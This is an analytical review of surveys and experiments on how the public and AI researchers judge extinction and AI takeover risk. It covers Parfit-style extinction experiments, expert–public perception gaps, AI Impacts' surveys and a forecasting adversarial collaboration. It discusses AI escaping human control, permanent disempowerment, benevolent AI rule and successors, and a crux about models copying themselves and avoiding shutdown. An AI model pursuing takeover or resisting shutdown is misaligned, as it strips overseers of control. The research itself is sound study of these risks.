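The Future of Life Institute later commissioned a national survey, but its questions were about policy. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. Their support could reflect what they expect to happen or what they value.

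### Whether extinction is much worse than near-extinction

Experiments can reveal more than polls about why people make a judgement, because researchers can change one assumption and see whether the judgement changes. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

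The main experiments used a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody will agree that these are in order from best to worst. Parfit asked which *difference* is greater, that between peace and the first war or that between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second. Schubert and colleagues replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. They counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if she thought the second difference was greater.

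In numbers, let no catastrophe have a badness of 0, and let the other two outcomes have badness b₈₀ and b₁₀₀. Extinction is uniquely bad if b₁₀₀ − b₈₀ > b₈₀, which means that it must be more than twice as bad as near-extinction. Deaths alone can't make it so, because extinction kills only 1.25 times as many people. But suppose someone counts the death of everyone now alive as 1, and the loss of everyone who would have lived later as F. If humanity would recover fully from the smaller catastrophe, the condition becomes

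1 + F > 2 × 0.8, or F > 0.6.

A participant therefore only has to think that losing the whole future would be more than three-fifths as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. If each of those lives counted as much as a present death, losing the future would be over a million times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

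Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. In one version, the catastrophe struck zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the catastrophe was the original one, but participants were reminded to consider long-term consequences. In a fourth, participants were told that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

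| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder was that humanity might have a long future if some people survive and will have none if everyone dies. Participants could have worked out almost all of this themselves, yet the reminder more than doubled the British share. Many people who gave what Parfit would consider the wrong answer evidently did so because they hadn't been thinking about the future, not because they had judged it unimportant.

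The sterility version supports the same conclusion. It makes the immediate harm smaller without changing what happens to future generations, so a smaller F is enough to make extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people ordinarily focus on the victims, and by that measure killing 80% is nearly as bad as killing everyone. The evidence for this is weaker in the United States, where the rise from 19% to 29% could be due to chance.

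Participants in the utopia version, who read that the future would be splendid, were much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad than participants who were only reminded that there would be a future. Some disagreements about extinction that appear to be about values are therefore empirical disagreements about how good the future will be. The size of the effect is uncertain because the utopia group also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and the other group did not.

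About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still chose the first difference when the future was a utopia. These participants come closest to disagreeing with Parfit about values, since they and he would be judging the same future. They may think that people who never come into existence lose nothing. When Schubert and colleagues asked in the first study whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint. Some participants may also not have believed in the utopia.

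All these percentages count only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. In the original version, that excluded 17% of the British participants and a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have misread the question. Others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for only a fifth of humanity to survive a catastrophe, or may have thought the world better off without people. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of why extinction is bad, but researchers studying disagreement about AI succession would want to hear from them most.

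### Badness, likelihood and priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in roughly the next century. In each sample, 66% to 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 6% to 10% said good. The 78% in the earlier study is not strictly comparable because its participants could only choose between "bad" and "not bad". Coleman and colleagues did not repeat Parfit's comparison.

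When asked what they had in mind, most participants said they pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved great suffering. They thought a painless extinction would be less bad, but on average still bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the dying. The concerns about progress and pain would lose much of their force if humans died out peacefully and AI successors carried on their science and art. The researchers didn't ask about that case, so the answers don't show whether participants would call it a catastrophe.

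Coleman and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction within a century. The median estimate was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Even so, when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, just behind law and order and ahead of better transport. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it should become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

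Two experiments tested whether these priorities depend on the beliefs that ought to support them. In the first, some of the 1,000 American participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But they did not give extinction any more priority over healthcare or education than the other participants did. In the second, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, against 12% among people without the training, but the two groups' priorities were again the same.

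The risk formula implies that people should become less concerned about a future when they come to think it less likely. These participants' priorities showed no sign of following that pattern. Coleman and colleagues suggest that the priorities may be relatively fixed, though the training may also have been too brief for people to apply it to an unfamiliar subject.

### Experts and the public rating the same statements

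The studies of extinction mention AI only as one possible cause. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about AI directly, using 71 short statements about what it will do or be in ten years. They recruited 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, about two-thirds of whom lived in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and value. The value question, "Assuming this development comes true, would you consider it positive or negative?", is close to a direct measure of badness. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

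*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), published in the journal *AI & Society*, is a peer-reviewed version of the same survey. Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the data come from early 2023, just after the first surge of publicity about ChatGPT.

On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (+25 against +13) and less negative (−4 against −20). These averages hide very different kinds of disagreement, as a few of the statements show.

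| "In ten years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | −23 | −37 |
| is humorous | +44 | −18 | +32 | +10 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 | −78 | −40 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 | +50 | +4 |
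| makes society more sustainable | +32 | −3 | +67 | +8 |
| acts according to moral concepts | +11 | −32 | +46 | −14 |

The two groups differed by 42 points on how likely AI is to escape human control but by only 5 on how good or bad that would be, so their disagreement was mostly empirical. On self-driving cars, they differed by 9 points on likelihood and 46 on value. Their widest gap in likelihood was over whether AI will be humorous, and their widest gap in value was over AI that acts according to moral concepts.

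Across all 71 statements, the experts' average ratings had a correlation with the public's of 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, so the two groups agreed more about which developments would be better or worse than about which were more likely. This is limited evidence of shared values. A correlation doesn't show whether one group rated the developments higher overall, and people will tend to agree on the order of a list that runs from AI improving people's health to AI destroying humanity.

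Many participants also seem not to have assumed what the question told them to. A more sustainable society sounds desirable almost by definition, yet the public's average rating of it was only +8. People may have been expressing distrust of AI, or doubt that it would make society more sustainable. The low rating for self-driving cars may have a similar explanation. The public thought these cars risky (+36) and the experts didn't (−11), so the two groups may have disagreed about how often the cars would crash. Telling people to assume that a development happens doesn't settle such disagreements about its consequences.

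The ratings of catastrophe are the hardest to take literally. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, the same as AI making people lonely, and rated misuse of AI by criminals as worse, at −66. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their table of averages shows the experts as far more negative. The median member of the public finished the survey in under ten minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. People reacting this way may choose the negative end of the scale for anything unpleasant, without considering how much worse one thing is than another.

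The experts' averages may be imprecise, because each of the 119 experts rated only 15 statements, so about 25 judged any given one. If their answers to a single statement varied as much as their answers overall, an average could easily be off by 20 points. The gap over the likelihood of losing control is probably real, but the near-agreement over how good or bad that would be could be partly chance.

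The same survey shows that likelihood and value need separate questions, because a person's forecasts don't reliably predict her values. Among the public, the correlation between a person's average rating of likelihood and her average rating of value was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the experts it was 0.39, so differences in expectation accounted for about 15% of the variation in their ratings of value. Perhaps the experts believed what they hoped, or perhaps people who expect AI to do a great deal of good are more likely to become AI researchers.

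Questions about "risk" are a poor substitute for separate questions about likelihood and value. People generally placed less value on statements they rated as riskier, with correlations of −0.75 for experts and −0.80 for the public, but the correlations between risk and likelihood were only 0.04 and 0.15. In everyday use, "risk" therefore seems to mean something much closer to badness than to probability multiplied by badness. A headline about the public seeing more risk in AI than experts do could easily mislead readers into thinking that the two groups made different forecasts.

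Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts discount risk, but this depends on which of their analyses is used. When they compared individuals, perceived benefit affected the experts' overall verdict about three times as strongly as perceived risk, and the public's about twice as strongly. When they compared statements instead, risk had almost the same effect in both groups.

The public viewed giving AI authority more negatively than the experts did. The public rated AI that makes political decisions at −50 and AI that administers justice at −43, while the experts gave −29 and −12. According to Petrova, an exploratory analysis in the journal version found that both groups generally approved of supportive systems, but that the public was more likely to treat autonomous ones as a severe threat. The public may therefore also view benevolent AI rule more negatively than experts do, although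 the statements did not specify whether the AI would rule well. Someone who opposes AI judges because they expect bad verdicts might accept an AI judge that was reliably fair.

Many comparisons between experts and the public use a single question that asks for both a forecast and a value judgment. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, 70% of technology experts and 37% of the public said that AI would have more negative than positive effects on inequalities of wealth. The experts may expect these inequalities to grow more than the public does, or they may mind them more.

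### From the public to researchers

The strongest evidence that the public's answers are a poor guide to other groups' values comes from Schubert and colleagues' extinction experiments. They recruited 71 people, mostly through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the original version of the task, 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public.

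The utopia version narrowed the gap between the specialists and the public from 62 points to 18. The specialists had little room to rise, but the public moved most of the way towards them after reading a few sentences about the future. The two groups seem to disagree less about what matters than their first answers suggest. This doesn't show that they share the same values, since someone can agree that losing a utopia would be terrible but think such a future too unlikely to guide policy.

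These specialists also do not represent AI researchers in general. Schubert and colleagues selected them for their commitment to preventing extinction, and many had probably encountered Parfit's argument before. Brauner's experts are closer to ordinary academics, and they also gave the destruction of humanity a much lower value than the public did. But they included people with only a basic knowledge of AI, and very few of the experts rated that statement. All the data predate the public argument about extinction that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

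The experiments' findings about why people judged as they did may apply to AI researchers better than the percentages do. People judged the same deaths differently depending on what they thought the future would contain, and researchers who argue about AI succession probably do too. Reminding someone who has worked on extinction for ten years that humanity has a future would probably have little effect on her judgment, but telling her whether the machines that replace humanity are conscious might have a large one. Testing this would require asking AI researchers to rate two descriptions of AI replacing humanity that differ only in whether the machines are conscious, which none of these studies did.

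## Surveys of AI researchers that combine likelihood and badness

In the most widely quoted surveys of AI researchers, respondents give the probability of an outcome described in terms such as "extremely bad" or "severe". To answer, a researcher has to predict what will happen and also decide which futures fit the description, so a single percentage combines both judgments. In the best experiments on values, participants say how likely a future is and then, separately, how good or bad it would be.

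Many of these percentages come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times among people who publish at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The questions have hardly changed, so the 2023 survey, the largest, is a good guide to the others.

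### Five degrees of good and bad

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. For the first, respondents had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (with human extinction given as an example).

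*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in a 2016 survey, the median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. In 2023, the median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 64% of respondents that year gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones still put at least 5% on extremely bad ones.

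This format preserves a good deal of information. By contrast, an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews had 103 researchers choose a single answer about AI's long-run impact on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected the impact to be very good or fairly good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. A researcher who sees an 85% chance of a wonderful future and a 15% chance of extinction can't express that well in one choice. She has to weigh the two futures against each other, and nobody can recover the weights from her answer.

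Even with five steps, respondents use their own values to judge how good or bad each future is. Two people could share the earlier forecast of 50% human-led flourishing, 20% benevolent AI rule, 15% conscious AI successors and 15% unconscious AI future, and still give different answers. Someone who cares mainly about human welfare might put benevolent AI rule under "on balance good" and the two futures without humans under "extremely bad", for a total of 30% in that category. Someone who thinks a species that can't govern itself has lost nearly everything would also put benevolent AI rule under "extremely bad", which raises the total to 50%.

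Respondents rate the impact "on humanity", so a successionist would also have to decide how to interpret that phrase. If she takes it literally, conscious AI successors are about as bad for humanity as anything could be, so she reports 30%, even though she would welcome the outcomes behind half of that figure. If she thinks of the successors as humanity's heirs, she reports 15%. A reader who knew her forecast and her values would still need to know how she had interpreted the question to work out her answer.

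### Extinction or something similarly severe

Each respondent received one of three versions of the second kind of question at random. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time frame.

| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Respondents in 2023 |
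|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Respondents must use their own values to judge what counts as "severe", especially when an outcome has to be as severe as extinction. One who values self-government highly may count benevolent AI rule, while another may exclude it because people would live well. If both give it a 20% probability, this alone will make their answers differ by 20 percentage points.

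Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she chose the broad wording to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people are still alive. She lists the ambiguity this creates among the survey's main weaknesses, since nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects that the share is low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance of human extinction" from this survey may therefore be substantially wrong. The figure is also not comparable with the AI experts' 3% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was for extinction alone.

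Other researchers have since adopted the wording, with small changes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The paper opens with a paraphrase that omits the word "severe", asking how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity". Benevolent AI rule clearly fits the paraphrase because it is permanent, but it fits the original only for people who also think it is terrible.

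The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members at a Harvard event, who answered a version of the question before the speakers began. The mean for AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and read a version with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". They also answered more than two years later, after rapid progress in AI. Because of these differences, the 34-point gap doesn't measure how much more dangerous the audience thought AI was.

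### Answers that don't fit together

Extinction, or equally severe disempowerment, would presumably count as extremely bad for humanity, so extremely bad outcomes should be at least as probable as extinction or disempowerment. But respondents in 2023 gave a mean probability of 9% to extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances.

Sampling error can't account for this. Nearly everyone answered the question about good and bad outcomes, and a random half of them answered the general version of the other question. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the 16.2% is 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points. The difference is even harder to explain because respondents gave the 9% figure assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Without that assumption, the risk should be lower, unless they expected weaker AI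 to do most of the damage.

A second mismatch concerns the cause of extinction. Extinction caused by humans failing to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by future AI advances, so the version about loss of control covers only some of the cases in the general version. Yet its mean was higher, at 19.4% against 16.2%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the two versions drew the same answers. The means differed in the same direction in 2022.

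Different time horizons explain very little of this. The mean estimate for the next 100 years was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.2% for all time. But the question about good and bad outcomes concerned the long run, and neither the general version nor the loss-of-control version set a deadline, so both mismatches remain.

The format of the questions may explain more. When people divide probability among several possibilities, their answers tend to shift towards an equal split, which psychologists call *partition dependence*. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 5% but moves a fifth of the way towards an equal split. With five outcomes, an equal share is 20%, so she answers 8%. With two outcomes (extinction or disempowerment happens, or it doesn't), an equal share is 50%, so she answers 14%. These figures are close to the actual means of 9% and 16.2%, but that doesn't prove respondents reasoned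 this way.

Naming a cause may have a similar effect. People sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. A researcher who has trouble picturing how "AI advances" could end humanity may find it easier once the question mentions machines that nobody can control.

The remaining explanation is that some respondents don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad. A researcher might see a 20% chance that AI takes permanent control and a 5% chance that it kills everyone, but think that people would live well under AI control. If she still counts the loss of power as severe, she can answer 25% to one question and 5% to the other without contradicting herself. She could also still consider AI control bad, since "on balance bad" is an available answer. A few respondents may welcome it.

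Framing probably explains more of the gap between 9% and 16.2% than values do. If values explained the whole gap, respondents would on average have put at least seven points, or more than two-fifths of the probability they gave to extinction or disempowerment, on outcomes they didn't consider extremely bad. That seems high for a group that called the same outcomes as severe as extinction. The mismatch over loss of control also shows that framing affects these answers, because no set of values can make a part more probable than the whole. Tolerance of AI rule could still account for some of the gap, but measuring how much would require also asking respondents how good or bad permanent disempowerment would be.

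Grace and colleagues drew a more reassuring conclusion, suggesting that respondents mostly meant extinction or disempowerment by "extremely bad" because the medians for the two kinds of question were close. The medians are weak evidence for this because respondents tend to give round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and few answer in between, so the median can be 5% for both questions while the means are seven points apart. An accurate summary of the 2023 results would give medians of 5% to 10% and means of 9% to 19%, depending on the wording.

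### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, during the public argument that followed Coxon's resignation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fullest press account. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed those from people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

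For the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can double when very few people change their minds, because so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If another 2% move from 5% to 10%, it becomes 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to make the median 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, from 1,489 answers.

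About a quarter of the respondents gave 25% or more. Even so, when asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. The share who chose much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%. Researchers could have chosen faster progress because they thought catastrophe was unlikely, because they thought it was likely but still decades away, or because they wouldn't mind AI systems taking over, and the survey was not designed to distinguish between these reasons.

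### Who answered, and what they meant

Critics of the surveys have mostly worried about who takes part. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% of those invited had responded. Researchers who see little danger in AI might have skipped the survey, and their answers would have lowered the mean. In the most extreme case, everyone who didn't respond would have said 0%, and the mean for all invited researchers would have been about 2.4% (0.15 × the respondents' mean of 16.2%). Nobody thinks that happened, but the answers alone can't rule it out.

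Grace has replied in detail in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. AI Impacts also offered payment to attract people who weren't especially interested. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so it is unlikely that many quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction.

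Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They wouldn't have taken the survey to promote a cause, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents called those impacts a particular interest of theirs, too few for campaigners to have produced the median on their own. She did find that women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher risks, so having fewer of them would have lowered the figures.

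Another objection is that people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and his colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who really believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. This makes it less likely that the 5% was careless, but it doesn't show that the figure is accurate. Grace says the figures are rough guesses and defends them mainly as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

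These replies to the concern about participation are fairly convincing. A peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also evaluates participation bias. But respondents in a perfectly representative sample would have had just as much trouble with the word "severe".

### What it means to be most worried

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the table, "concerned" means a respondent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

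| Scenario | Concerned |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The order changed little in the fourth survey. False information again came first, with 83% of respondents concerned about it, while 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues warn against concluding that AI researchers see deepfakes as a bigger risk than a takeover. Respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and the results can't separate these reasons.

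A researcher might give widespread false information a probability of 95% and extinction a probability of 5%. If risk is likelihood multiplied by badness, false information would be the greater risk only if extinction were less than 19 times as bad. Almost nobody would accept on reflection that extinction is less than 19 times as bad, so researchers who are more concerned about deepfakes are probably not multiplying likelihood by badness. They may be responding mostly to likelihood, or to how easily they can imagine each scenario.

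How much concern researchers report also depends on how soon they expect the harm. A researcher may think that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity but that nothing powerful enough to do so will exist before 2070. She can truthfully say that extinction deserves little concern over the next thirty years. But if she is asked how likely extinction is, with no deadline, she will say 20% and look like one of the more worried respondents. Even when a question sets no time limit, people usually worry more about things that are already happening.

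O'Donovan and colleagues, a UK-based team, published an even larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, with more than 4,000 respondents. According to Portfolio, only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings. A respondent can think existential risk is serious and still name something else as her main concern. If all 4,000 had ranked existential risk second and given it a probability of 20%, none would have named it as their main concern. An open question also favours problems that come to mind quickly, such as those in the news that month.

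The UK-based survey also has a participation problem. AI Impacts reports that the response rate was 4% and that the organisers apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Even if the 3% is right for all AI researchers, it measures their priorities, not how probable they think an existential catastrophe is or how bad they think it would be.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the risks that most concerned experts were not always those rated most severe. The 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the concentration of power second, with 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth for severity. The paper suggests that risks outside an expert's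 own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. Also, experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their main concerns from the whole list.

The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, but its definition involves value judgments. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Observers could count the deaths and financial losses, but they would have to debate whether damage to democracy was civilisation-scale.

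The countable parts of the definition also involve value judgments. By treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally sufficient, the definition equates one death with $100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a different event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050. This equates one death with $2 billion, 20,000 times as much. The median expert gave this event a probability of 62%, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Readers can work out these exchange rates from the definitions, but not the ones a respondent applies when she has to interpret "severe".

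### Lost value, causes of catastrophe and moral status

Some surveys of specialists have asked more explicitly for a value judgement. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave a median answer of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

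This wording can't be mistaken for a question about deaths. But a commenter on the results pointed out that a phrase like "less than maximum potential" hides normative differences. Two people can agree about what will happen and how good it will be, yet give different answers because they disagree about the best possible future. Suppose both expect benevolent AI rule and value it at 8. One thinks the best possible future is a peaceful, prosperous Earth, worth 10, so a fifth of the value has been lost. The other hopes for flourishing civilisations across many galaxies, worth 1,000, and thinks more than 99% has been lost. Only the second will say that the future is drastically worse than it could have been.

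In the same year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who worked on AI safety or governance to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The scenarios were a rapid takeover by a superintelligence, a gradual takeover by AI systems that seek influence, a future in which AI pursues easily measured goals at the expense of what people really want, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. On average, the 75 respondents judged the five about equally likely to have been the cause.

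This format removes one source of disagreement, because respondents who disagree about the overall risk can still agree about its causes, but it doesn't remove the value judgement. Two people could share the earlier forecast of 20% benevolent AI rule, 15% conscious AI successors and 15% unconscious AI future. Someone who regards all three as existential catastrophes will say that, given a catastrophe, there is a 40% chance it was benevolent AI rule (20 out of 50), while someone who counts only the futures without humans will say 0%. Roughly equal averages can also result from very different patterns of opinion. Everyone may have thought the scenarios equally likely, or the respondents may have formed five camps, each certain of a different one.

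Bensinger's and Clarke's surveys record what their respondents thought five years ago, before the release of ChatGPT. Those forecasts may have changed since then, and the ambiguities in the surveys' wording remain.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines the beliefs behind the estimates, using a survey of 111 AI experts. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of the disagreement may therefore be empirical and might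 shrink if these experts knew the arguments, though people who already find a danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

The experts in Field's survey also disagreed about whether AI systems may be *moral patients*, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. This matters for AI succession because an expert who thinks machines could be moral patients has a reason to see some value in a future that contains only machines. One expert may answer "no" on empirical grounds, because they think no machine will ever experience anything. Another may accept that machines could have experiences but answer "no" on evaluative grounds, because they think that only human interests matter or that a being needs a living body before its interests count.

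## Studies that trace where opposing experts part ways

Two studies have looked for the point where the reasoning of opposing AI experts diverges, which a survey may not reveal. In one, forecasters who disagreed about extinction argued with each other for eight weeks. In the other, researchers used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. Both sets of researchers found that the opposing sides expect different things to happen, and the second concluded that values play a fairly small part in the dispute over existential risk. The studies are good evidence that the empirical disagreement is very large, but because of what the researchers asked and whom they compared, they are much weaker evidence that the disagreement over values is small.

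### Eight weeks of argument

After the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI, and critics suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's follow-up, an *adversarial collaboration* that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents must show they can describe each other's views fairly, and they try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

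The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% during the tournament. The researchers expected the concerned participants to put it above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

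All 22 forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The institute defined this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that the world economy's annual output would stay below $1 trillion, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

At the start, the median sceptic gave this event a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six cited policy responses to AI, rather than the sceptics' arguments, as their reason. Politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

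Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When participants wrote down the best arguments for each side, sceptics and their opponents described the sceptics' case in much the same way: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and most of the arguments for danger are theoretical. The two groups also gave similar accounts of the concerned group's case. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

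### Looking for a question that would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and researchers proposed about 250, and the institute collected quick forecasts on 33 and more careful forecasts on four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it was.

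The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The institute illustrates the crux's effect with two participants under aliases: Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

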